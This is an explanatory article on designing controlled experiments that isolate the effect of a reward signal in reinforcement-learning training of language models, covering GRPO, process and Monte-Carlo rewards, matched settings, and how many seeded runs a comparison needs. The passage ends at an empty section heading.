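# Controlled experiments for isolating the effect of a training signal

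## Training signals and what a fair comparison holds fixed

In a controlled experiment on a training signal, researchers train the same language model several times, changing only the reward, and compare the resulting models on problems that were not used in training. The purpose is to find out whether the reward caused an improvement, which could also come from stronger starting weights, longer training, more suitable training problems or chance. The issue comes up often in work on mathematical reasoning, where researchers have proposed many rewards that grade the steps of a solution as well as its answer, and where the disputed gains can be as small as a percentage point or two of accuracy.

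### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token based on the text so far. In each round of training, the policy generates several solutions to a problem, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The *training signal* is the reward or label that determines which solutions, or which parts of them, the optimizer favors. For problems with a checkable answer, the grade usually comes from a *verifier*, a program that extracts the final answer from the solution and compares it with the known one. Researchers call this setup reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards,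 or RLVR.

Much of this work uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of $G$ solutions to one prompt and grades each against the rest of the group. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, write the advantage of solution $g$, whose reward is $R_g$, as

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\operatorname{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

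where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group, $\operatorname{std}(R)$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Take a group of four solutions in which the first is right and the others are wrong, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The right solution gets the advantage 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. For every token, the update then takes the direction in weight space that would make the token more likely and multiplies it by a number, the token's credit. In ordinary GRPO the credit of a token is the advantage of the solution that contains it.

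If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the probability that $G$ solutions are all right or all wrong as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of solving the problem. With four solutions and a success rate of one in ten, this is 66%. The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, got every sampled solution wrong on 45.6% of the prompts drawn from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

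### Outcome rewards and dense rewards

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. A *dense reward*, or process reward, gives separate credit to intermediate steps or tokens. The two differ most on a solution that is correct until its last line. Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 45 and divides the rest equally among 3 shelters, and the problem asks how many rolls each shelter gets. The answer is 9. One of the wrong solutions in the group above calculates 72 and then 27 correctly, but gets the final division wrong.

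| Step | Outcome reward: credit in GRPO | Monte-Carlo reward: change in value | PRM: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 12 = 72 | −0.58 | 0.25 to 0.50: +0.25 | 1 |
| 72 − 45 = 27 | −0.58 | 0.50 to 0.75: +0.25 | 1 |
| 27 ÷ 3 = 8 | −0.58 | 0.75 to 0: −0.75 | 0 |

Under the outcome reward, the two correct steps lose as much probability as the slip.

A *Monte-Carlo reward* values a partial solution by trying it out. The policy continues the partial solution $K$ times, the verifier checks where each continuation ends, and the value is the share that end correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes this as

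$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left(a(\tau^{(k)}) = a^*\right)$$

where $a(\tau^{(k)})$ is the final answer of continuation $k$ and $a^*$ is the right answer. A harder version of the estimate is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues cut each solution at five fixed positions and credit each of the six resulting segments with the change in value from its start to its end. The table does the same step by step, with invented values for $K = 4$: one attempt in four succeeds from the bare problem, two after the multiplication, three after the subtraction, and none once the wrong answer is on the page. The three changes add up to −0.25. That is the reward of the solution minus the value at the start, because the values in between cancel, so the Monte-Carlo reward distributes over the steps a total that the outcome reward charges to the solution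 as a whole.

Singh and colleagues keep the GRPO advantage and add this term to it. In the example, each good step would then receive −0.58 + 0.25 = −0.33, and the slip would receive −1.33. The good steps would still lose probability, but less than under the GRPO advantage alone. Tripling the weight on the Monte-Carlo term would raise their advantage to +0.17, so they would gain a little probability.

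A *process reward model* (PRM) is a separate trained model that reads a solution and scores each step. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on about 800,000 steps that people had labeled positive, negative or neutral. Real PRMs output probabilities, so the 1, 1 and 0 in the table are idealized.

PRM scores have to be converted into credit for each token, and the conversion rule can determine whether a step gains or loses probability. *DeepSeekMath* normalizes the step scores over the whole group and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. Suppose the other two wrong solutions also have three steps and go wrong only in the last one. The group then has twelve steps, nine of them right, and the solution in the table gets credits of −0.58, −1.15 and −1.73, so even its first step, which is correct, loses probability.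 Agrawal and colleagues sum the raw scores first and normalize afterward. With the same twelve scores, their method gives credits of +0.81, −0.27 and −1.35, so the first step gains probability. A description of the training signal as "a PRM reward" is therefore incomplete without the conversion rule.

PRMs and Monte-Carlo rewards also measure different things. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a PRM as evaluating whether the current step is correct, and a Monte-Carlo estimate as predicting whether the solution will still end up correct. A step that restates the problem is correct but doesn't change the estimate. A wrong step may barely lower the estimate if the policy usually corrects the error. The estimate also depends on which policy completes the solution, so the value of the same step changes as the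 policy improves.

The term "PRM" is used for both sides of this distinction. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers use it for a model of eventual success, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) ties PRM labels to whether the step is correct and warns that they need not show whether the solution is on the right path. Many PRMs are trained on Monte-Carlo labels, which mixes the two ideas in one model. Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects performance on a benchmark where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. A PRM trained on 860,000 Monte-Carlo-labeled samples reached an average F1 score of 40.1, compared with 56.5 for one trained on 264,000 human-labeled samples.

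### The quantity to estimate

Call each training configuration in the experiment an *arm*. A run's *seed* is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the tokens that the policy draws. Let $\mathrm{Acc}(a, s, b)$ be the accuracy, on held-out problems, of the model that arm $a$ produces with seed $s$ once it has used up budget $b$. The effect of the signal is then

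$$\Delta(b) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{Acc}(\text{new reward}, s, b) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{reference reward}, s, b)\right]$$

for two arms that differ in the reward and in nothing else.

The comparison averages over seeds because a claim about a reward concerns every model that the recipe could produce, and one run yields only one such model. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a single trained agent to one laboratory rat, and the algorithm with all its settings to the subspecies. Timing one rat in a maze is not enough to describe the subspecies. If both arms use the same seeds, and so see the same prompts in the same order, each seed gives one paired difference and part of the chance variation cancels.

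Accuracy here usually means *pass@1*, the share of single sampled answers that are correct. Singh and colleagues estimate it from eight sampled solutions to each of 200 held-out problems. A reported effect is incomplete without the training budget and its unit. An *equal-update comparison* stops both arms after the same number of optimizer steps, whereas a *matched-compute comparison* gives them the same total of generated tokens or machine time, including reward computation. The two comparisons can give different results because some dense rewards require a lot of extra text.

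### What has to match

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) divides this kind of training into a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts. *DeepSeekMath* divides it into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm. In both, the reward is one of several components, so an experiment on the reward has to hold the others fixed, along with the measuring procedure. A change in any item below can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the signal.

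- Starting weights. If one arm begins from a model with more mathematical pre-training, its higher final score may reflect what that model could already do.
- Optimizer and settings. A higher learning rate moves the model further with each update and can pass for a more informative reward. The name of the algorithm does not settle the matter either: *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a GRPO variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which turns the +1.73 and −0.58 of the worked example into +0.75 and −0.25.
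- Prompts and their order. An arm with more problems near the policy's own level meets fewer uniform groups and may learn faster under any reward. A mismatch can also creep in through the code. Patterson and colleagues warn that with one global seed, an arm that draws extra random numbers (for Monte-Carlo continuations, say) falls out of step with its partner; separate random number generators for separate components prevent this.
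- Sampling settings. The number of solutions per prompt, the temperature (how freely the policy departs from its likeliest tokens) and the length limit all shape what there is to learn. In one of Singh and colleagues' setups, a limit of 380 tokens cut off 73% of the initial solutions, so part of any arm's progress consisted in learning to finish in time.
- Verifier. An arm whose verifier accepts more answer formats collects more reward for the same mathematics. Singh and colleagues' default verifier also accepted answers outside the required box, and some runs gradually stopped boxing their answers, which can bias a comparison in either direction.
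- Evaluation. Different test problems or instructions move the score without any change in the model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, describe testing their untrained model on direct answers without written reasoning, so the 30.6-point gain of their best arm over it may include the benefit of writing out the steps.
- Checkpoint rule. Picking the best saved model from each run favors the arm with the noisier curve or the more frequent tests. Singh and colleagues take the first evaluation at or after the budget.
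- Budget. An arm that trains longer, or generates more text per update, may owe its lead to the extra work.

"The same settings" can mean that the arms share one learning rate or that they share a procedure for choosing one. A dense reward changes the size of the updates, so a learning rate that suits the new reward may make the reference arm perform worse than it could. When an experiment tunes each arm separately, Patterson and colleagues ask that it at least try the same number of settings for each. They add that designers know their own method best and tend to leave the baseline untuned.

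### Matching prompts when the solutions diverge

An experimenter can give both arms identical data throughout supervised learning, but only until the first update in reinforcement learning. Before that update, two arms with the same weights, prompts and random numbers generate the same solutions. Afterward, their weights differ, their solutions start to differ, and each arm learns from its own. *DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence on how much this matters. It compared fine-tuning on correct solutions from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct solutions from the current model. The two performed similarly early in training, when the current model still resembled the starting model, but the version with fresh solutions performed clearly better later.

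When an experiment compares rewards, matching the data means giving both arms the same prompts and letting their solutions differ, because the reward's effect includes changes in the solutions the policy writes. For example, if a reward leads the policy to write out its arithmetic, the policy will later train on solutions with the arithmetic written out, and its final accuracy will include whatever it learned from them. Forcing both arms to train on the same solutions throughout would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

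Training on shared solutions answers a narrower question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, and differences in the solutions or rewards cannot explain the gap because there were none. Similarly, keeping the model fixed and varying the reward on stored solutions would isolate the reward's direct effect on the updates, without its effect on the solutions the model generates later. This is a useful diagnostic, but it does not estimate $\Delta(b)$.

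### Density and information

Even when two arms match on every item in the list, the cause of a difference between them can be unclear, because rewards vary in density (how finely they divide credit within a solution) and in information (how much they reveal about the correct solution). *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines kinds of supervision by what the learner observes. Under outcome supervision, the learner observes each full solution and its final result. Process supervision adds a label for whether each step was valid, and partial supervision gives that label only at every $k$-th step. Density and information rise together under these definitions, but in actual experiments one can change without the other.

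Palandye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the same hyperparameters for every reward. Their process reward is the proportion of the model's steps that match the calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for overlong chains. It led to 63.73% accuracy, against 53.75% for the outcome reward. They attribute the gap to granularity. But the process reward is one number per solution, so GRPO gives every token of the solution the same credit, as it does under the outcome reward. The process reward also used the intermediate results of a worked solution, which let it rank solutions whose final answers were all wrong. The experiment is evidence that this information is valuable, but it doesn't establish whether denser rewards help. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) raises the same doubt. It varies the weight on a trace-match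 reward from 0 to 1 at a roughly constant training budget, but a higher weight adds more information about the correct path, whatever its effect on the credit given to individual steps.

Agrawal and colleagues come closer to varying density alone, because they used the same PRM in two ways. They either multiplied its step scores into a single reward per solution or kept the scores separate and credited each step. On MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 14.2% with the single reward and 34.0% with step-level credit. They then gated both versions, using the verifier's reward wherever it could tell the solutions apart and the PRM elsewhere. The scores rose to 39.6% and 41.6%, so giving the PRM a smaller role cut the apparent benefit of density from 19.8 points to 2.0. This suggests that step-level credit had mainly limited the damage from relying on an imperfect PRM.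 The comparison also doesn't isolate density completely, because multiplying the scores lets one low score pull down the reward for the whole solution.

The earliest separation, by Lightman and colleagues, is still the cleanest. They stopped labeling each solution at its first mistake to limit what they call the information advantage of process supervision. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision then convey that every step is right, and for an incorrect one, process supervision adds only the location of the first error. They point out that their large-scale comparison was still flawed, because the process-supervised reward model (PRM) was trained on about a tenth as many solutions as the outcome-supervised one, and its solutions were skewed toward wrong answers. So they ran a smaller study on identical solutions with three kinds of label: step labels from a large PRM, whole-solution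 labels from the same PRM, and a check of the final answer. Because the step labels and whole-solution labels come from the same PRM, the gap between them measures the benefit of locating the error. The gap between the whole-solution labels and the answer check measures the benefit of a better judge, which can catch faulty reasoning behind a right answer. Both gaps were positive. The study measured how well the resulting reward models picked correct solutions out of many candidates but did not train a policy on their scores, so it does not estimate $\Delta(b)$ for reinforcement learning.

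A Monte-Carlo reward falls between these cases. It uses no worked solution or human labels, only the verifier and final answer that the outcome reward already uses. But it requires generating additional text for the continuations and checking each one with the verifier, so it provides more information than a single check of the answer.

### Comparing two finished systems

Published claims about rewards often rest on looser comparisons. Suppose System A scores 61% on a benchmark and System B scores 54%. System A started from a model with extra mathematical pre-training, used a PRM, trained on 40,000 prompts and allowed solutions of 4,000 tokens. System B started from a general model, used an outcome reward, trained on 8,000 prompts and cut solutions off at 1,000 tokens. With two options for each of four factors, there are sixteen possible systems, and the comparison covers two of them. Changing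 only the reward could have a different effect under each of the eight combinations of the other three factors, and the seven-point gap identifies none of these effects. The PRM might add ten points on long solutions and nothing on short ones, or it might lower System A's score by three points while the better starting model more than offsets the loss.

A controlled experiment measures just one of those eight effects, and the only way to learn how far the result generalizes is to repeat the experiment with another model or another length limit. Comparing finished systems is also useful. Patterson and colleagues accept it for a practitioner who must choose between two code-bases and wants to know which performs better without modification.

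In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of comparison for the game Connect Four. They compared a traditional policy with one built on a Qwen language model, each with and without a dense reward. They do not attribute the difference between the two policies to any single factor, because the architecture, training data and update rule all differ. In a separate control, they kept the reward for winning and the initial weights the same and reversed only the sign of a rule-based dense reward. Over three seeds and 180 games per arm, the policy won 57.2% of games with no dense reward, 46.7% with the dense reward and 2.8% with its sign reversed. The sign reversal is the only candidate cause of the 44-point drop between the last two figures. The drop shows that the policy responded strongly to the dense reward, but not that the reward helped, since the policy won more often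 without it.

Their audit of the earlier runs also found two faults that a list of matched settings would not reveal. The dense reward came from a stored table of scores, and only 34% of lookups during training found an entry in one arm and 43% in the other. The logs also showed that updates to the language-model policy did not follow the written rule. A batch with an advantage of −1.70 entered the loss with a positive weight of 0.25, so training raised the probability of moves that the rule would have made less likely. Logging the credit that reaches the optimizer in every arm would expose either fault before anyone compares win rates.

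## Statistical theory: how many training runs a comparison needs

The effect $\Delta(b)$ is an average over seeds, which an experimenter has to estimate from the few runs the budget allows. Two arms that match on everything but the reward will still score differently by chance. The number of runs needed depends on the size of those chance differences and the smallest effect the experimenter wants to detect.

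### Runs, problems and answers

Measured accuracy varies by chance for three reasons. Training again with another seed produces a different model, another set of test problems could be easier or harder, and a model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the three separately for small agents that look for a ball on a grid, with maps in place of test problems. Suppose an arm has $S$ runs, and each resulting model gives $R$ answers to each of $M$ problems. In these terms, the variance of the arm's mean accuracy is

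$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{problem}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{problem}}}{SM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{SMR}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance in true accuracy between models trained with different seeds, and $\sigma^2_{\text{problem}}$ is the variance in problem difficulty that all models share. The third term covers differences between models in which problems are easier, and the last covers randomness in individual answers. If both arms are tested on the same problems and the claim concerns only those problems, the shared difficulty cancels from the difference.

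With a single run ($S = 1$), adding answers and problems shrinks every term except $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, which stays at full size. A thousand answers per problem would measure that one model's accuracy precisely but would not show how accurate a model trained with another seed would be. Researchers who re-evaluate published models, discussed in a later section, face the same limit.

In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) tested Cue-GRPO, a method that gives extra credit to correct solutions that take a rare approach. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Cue-GRPO and with ordinary GRPO, then sampled 256 answers from each model to each of 90 AIME problems. The Cue-GRPO model gave 2.52 more correct answers per problem on average, a lead of about one point in pass@1. Resampling the problems gave a 95% interval of 1.14 to 4.09 extra correct answers, and a sign test across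 problems gave p = 0.049. When they repeated the training of both models with two more seeds, Cue-GRPO trailed both times, by 0.1 and 0.5 points. The original interval described the first two models well, but it didn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

### Test-set error on 30 problems and on 500

If a model gives one answer per problem and its true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

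$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

One year of the AIME has 30 problems. At $p = 0.5$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about ±18 points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard error is 2.2 points and the margin is ±4.4 points.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that a checkpoint from one of Verma's training runs scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 trivia questions. On 500 questions from each source, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Verma had been choosing between checkpoints based on gaps smaller than those drops.

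Sampling more answers per problem helps up to a point. Suppose the model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. The variance of 0.25 in the formula then splits into 0.09 from differences between problems and 0.16 from randomness in the model's answers, and only the second part shrinks with more answers per problem.

| Answers per problem | Standard error, 30 problems | Standard error, 500 problems |
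|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 8 | 6.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 5.5 points | 1.3 points |

When two models are tested on separate sets of problems, the standard errors of the difference between them are $\sqrt{2}$ times the single-answer errors, or 12.9 and 3.2 points. Testing both models on the same problems can reduce the error. Suppose that on the same 500 problems one model alone solves 40, the other alone solves 25, and they agree on the rest. The gap is 3 points and its standard error is only 1.6, because the problems on which the models agree contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty. Verma recommends analyzing such data either with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems on which the models disagree, or by resampling the problems in pairs.

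### The number of runs per arm

Suppose each arm has $n$ independent runs, and the scores within an arm have standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the two means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts the difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed in 80% of experiments (its *power*), the true effect $\Delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting $\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives the general formula

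$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Verma applies it to a training setup in which runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of about 5 points.

| Effect to detect | Result of the formula | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15.7 | 16 |
| 3 points | 43.6 | 44 |
| 2 points | 98.1 | 99 |

The two-point comparison takes 198 training runs in all. Since $\Delta$ enters as a square, halving the effect quadruples the bill.

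With three runs per arm, a common number in published work, the same arithmetic gives a real five-point effect a 23% chance of reaching significance. (One caption in Verma's book calls a five-point gain defensible at three seeds, which contradicts the formula.) The standard error is 4.1 points, so an observed gap must be at least 8 points to count as significant. Any experiment that detects the five-point effect therefore overstates it by at least 60%.

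The $\sigma$ in the formula must be the spread between runs with different seeds. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run or the test-set error from the previous subsection, though both are easier to obtain. The measured spread between runs includes some answer noise, because each run is scored on a finite number of answers. This is appropriate if the main experiment uses the same evaluation. For small samples, the normal approximation slightly underestimates the number of runs needed. A t-test, which accounts for $\sigma$ being an estimate, needs 17 runs per arm instead of 16 in the first case.

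Reducing $\sigma$ is as useful as adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, runs with 4-bit weights had about a third of the spread of runs with 16-bit weights, so the comparison needed about 7 seeds instead of 56. However, the result then describes training with 4-bit weights rather than 16-bit weights.

### What paired seeds change

When both arms use the same seeds, the experimenter can analyze the difference within each pair. If the two arms have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and their scores have correlation $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of one paired difference is

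$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

With equal spreads this is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so the required number of pairs is the earlier $n$ multiplied by $(1-\rho)$. For $\sigma = 5$ points:

| Correlation between arms | 5-point effect | 3-point effect | 2-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 pairs | 44 pairs | 99 pairs |
| 0.5 | 8 pairs | 22 pairs | 50 pairs |
| 0.8 | 4 pairs | 9 pairs | 20 pairs |

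The smallest entries in the table are again too low. A paired t-test would need about six pairs where the table has four. If the correlation is negative, the paired differences vary more than differences between unrelated runs.

A shared seed gives both arms the same prompts, the same first solutions and the same starting values for any randomly initialized weights. After the first update, the arms' solutions diverge and the seed no longer keeps chance events the same in both. One arm may then sample a useful solution that the other never does. Each setup needs its own measurement of how correlated the arms' results remain at the end of training.

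Pairing runs by seed may help very little. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent on the same 30 seeds and reports standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, with a 95% interval of 20.8 to 29.5 points for the paired gap. That interval implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 12 points, as they would if the two sets of runs were unrelated. The correlation was therefore close to zero, and pairing did not reduce the number of runs needed. But the two agents had different architectures and could not start from identical weights, whereas runs that train one language model with two different rewards have more in common at the start. The three seed pairs in Cao and colleagues' experiment do share a starting model, and their pass@1 scores have a correlation of almost −1, but three pairs are far too few to estimate a correlation.

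Pairing has almost no downside when the correlation is zero, so it is a sensible default. But an experimenter who wants to use fewer runs because they expect a high correlation should justify that with a pilot study.

### Run-to-run spreads measured in 2026

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. After several weeks of interpreting differences between training recipes, they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 test items, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Each model always chose its most likely next token, so random sampling of answers did not contribute to the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated the error from the choice of test items at ±3.4 points. The corresponding margin for training variation in a single run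 is ±8.6 points. Every effect of data or recipe that they had inferred from single runs was smaller than the range across the three seeds.

The low score doesn't look like ordinary variation between runs. That model left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and it scored about 20 points lower on logic problems. If roughly one run in three fails this way, the normal distribution that the power formula assumes fits the scores poorly, and a three-run average depends mostly on how many failures it includes.

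Three runs also give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points, which means that detecting a five-point effect could take anywhere from 4 to 482 runs per arm. Using the central estimate of 4.4 points, they calculated that 90% power would require about 11 seeds per arm for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for a 3.2-point effect. They had the resources for neither. Their experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which every run learns from the same text. Reinforcement learning adds variation from the policy's own solutions, so the 4.4-point estimate doesn't carry over directly.

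The audit by Reveron-Fonseca is on a far smaller scale, with networks of 2,919 and 11,367 parameters, but its 30 seeds per arm allow much better estimates. With one evaluation per run, detecting a true gap in final success takes 43 paired seeds for 5 points, 11 for 10 points and 3 for 20 points. The count depends heavily on the outcome measure:

| Outcome | Paired seeds for a 10-point gap, one evaluation per run | With three evaluations per run |
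|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 11 | 9 |
| Average success over training | 3 | 2 |
| Yes-or-no verdict that the agent learned the task | 93 | 46 |

Further evaluations save only two seeds when comparing final success, because most of the variation comes from real differences between trained agents. They halve the number of seeds needed when comparing the verdict, which depends on whether a noisy curve crosses a threshold, because evaluation noise accounts for 76% of its variance. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents with new random numbers, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents of the better-performing kind.

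Given these figures, a fixed rule such as "use ten seeds" can't suit every experiment. Ten pairs would be nearly enough for a 10-point gap in final success, more than enough for average success and far too few for the verdict. The spread also varies between setups. In Cao and colleagues' three GRPO runs, pass@1 had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, partly because accuracy on the AIME problems was only about 8%. In Verma's setup, the standard deviation was 5 points. Under the power formula, a ninefold difference in $\sigma$ means an 80-fold difference in the number of runs needed.

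Different measures can support different conclusions, even within one experiment. Cao and colleagues also report pass@256, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 256. Cue-GRPO led on this measure in all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. A t-interval from these differences runs from 0.8 to 6.0 points, while the interval for pass@1 runs from −1.8 to +2.1. This pattern fits the method's purpose of preserving rare solutions. But with 90 problems, the leads correspond to only three, four and two additional problems solved, and the interval doesn't measure how the result would vary on other problems.

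*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a steadier result. Its method, VEPO, adds a bonus to GRPO for spreading probability over many different correct solutions. The two methods were compared using three shared seeds on six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 answers sampled per problem. VEPO's average accuracy was higher by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. If the paired differences are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the smaller model is about 1.8 to 2.6 points, so three pairs can be enough to detect a two-point effect when the differences are this consistent.

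That interval depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption, which three values can't test. A sign-flip test avoids the assumption by computing how often randomly reversing the signs of the differences would produce a mean as extreme as the observed one. Three pairs allow only eight sign patterns, so even when every difference favors the new method, the two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six pairs. Fu and colleagues accordingly treat their three seeds as evidence of repeatability and avoid strong claims of significance. Few comparisons of rewards use many more seeds, although Singh and colleagues ran many in the matched-compute experiments described in a later section.

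### Earlier work on seeds in reinforcement learning

Researchers met this problem in simulated robot control well before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that seeds alone can produce a significant difference, but not how often they do.

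Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often tests find a significant difference between runs of the same algorithm. They first compared two supposedly different algorithms with five seeds each and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), then revealed that both were the same program. Next they took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and counted false alarms. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave false alarms slightly more often than the nominal 5%. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by drawing repeatedly from the observed scores with replacement, gave false alarms about 10% of the time. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

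They also worked through a power analysis. A pilot with five seeds per arm found a gap of 1,382 reward points between two variants of an algorithm, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The gap was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). They calculated a 51% chance of missing a real gap of that size with five seeds, and 19% with ten. They ran ten, and the test gave p = 0.0037. The pilot is the weak point, because small samples underestimate the standard deviation on average. In one of their examples the correct number of seeds is 17, but an unlucky five-run pilot would give an estimate of 7. They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula gives, but few people who train large language models can afford that many runs.

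According to Reveron-Fonseca's summary, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommended that researchers who can do only a few runs report intervals and robust averages, such as the interquartile mean, which uses only the middle half of the scores. Robust averages need fewer runs because they discount extreme ones. Discounting them is a drawback when they are failures that users of the method would also encounter, as the collapsed Greek model may be. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) keep the ordinary mean in *Position* for this reason.

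Jordan and colleagues also present the most pessimistic estimate. They ran eight algorithms on fourteen classic tasks about 334,000 times per combination, treated the results as the truth and simulated smaller experiments by drawing from them. With all tasks weighted equally, the bootstrap intervals reached their stated confidence level only at 50 to 100 seeds per combination. Identifying significant differences could take hundreds to thousands. Ranking eight algorithms is harder than comparing two rewards on one test, so these numbers don't apply directly to a controlled experiment on a training signal. Jordan and colleagues propose controlled experiments on how an algorithm works as a complement to rankings, which require too much computation to do properly.

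### When a null result is evidence of equality

A test that finds no significant difference may simply have too few runs. Suppose a new reward and a reference reward are each trained with the same five seeds, and the paired differences are +4, −3, +5, −1 and +2 points. The mean is +1.4 and its standard error is 1.5, so p is about 0.4. This result does not show that the rewards perform equally well, because the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +5.6 points and includes gains that many papers would report as their main result.

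In an *equivalence test*, the default assumption is that the two conditions differ by enough to matter. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin within which a difference would not matter, say ±2 points. To conclude that the conditions are equivalent, the researcher must reject both the hypothesis that the true difference is −2 or lower and the hypothesis that it is +2 or higher, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margin. In the example, that interval runs from −1.8 to +4.6, so five seeds are not enough to establish either a difference or equivalence.

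If the true difference is zero and the paired differences have standard deviation $s$, an equivalence test with margin $m$ reaches 80% power with about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, s^2}{m^2}$$

pairs. With the $s$ of 3.4 points from the example and a margin of 2, that is 25 pairs. Showing that a dense reward adds nothing can thus be as expensive as showing that it helps.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos come close to the error in the example. They trained on 15,607 examples selected by a quality score and on the same number drawn at random, and got accuracies of 69.5% and 69.0%. They headed this result with the claim that data selection does nothing. If each figure comes from one run with the 4.4-point spread they had measured, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.5 ± 12 points.

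A difference can also be significant but too small to matter. Reveron-Fonseca wanted to know whether the larger agent's advantage came from its memory, and decided in advance that only a gap of at least 15 points over a memory-free agent of the same size would count. When the memory-free agent also received the time step as an input, the gap was 3.3 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 6.0. The difference was significant after correction, but the hypothesis failed because the whole interval lay below 15 points.

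### Several rewards, several tests

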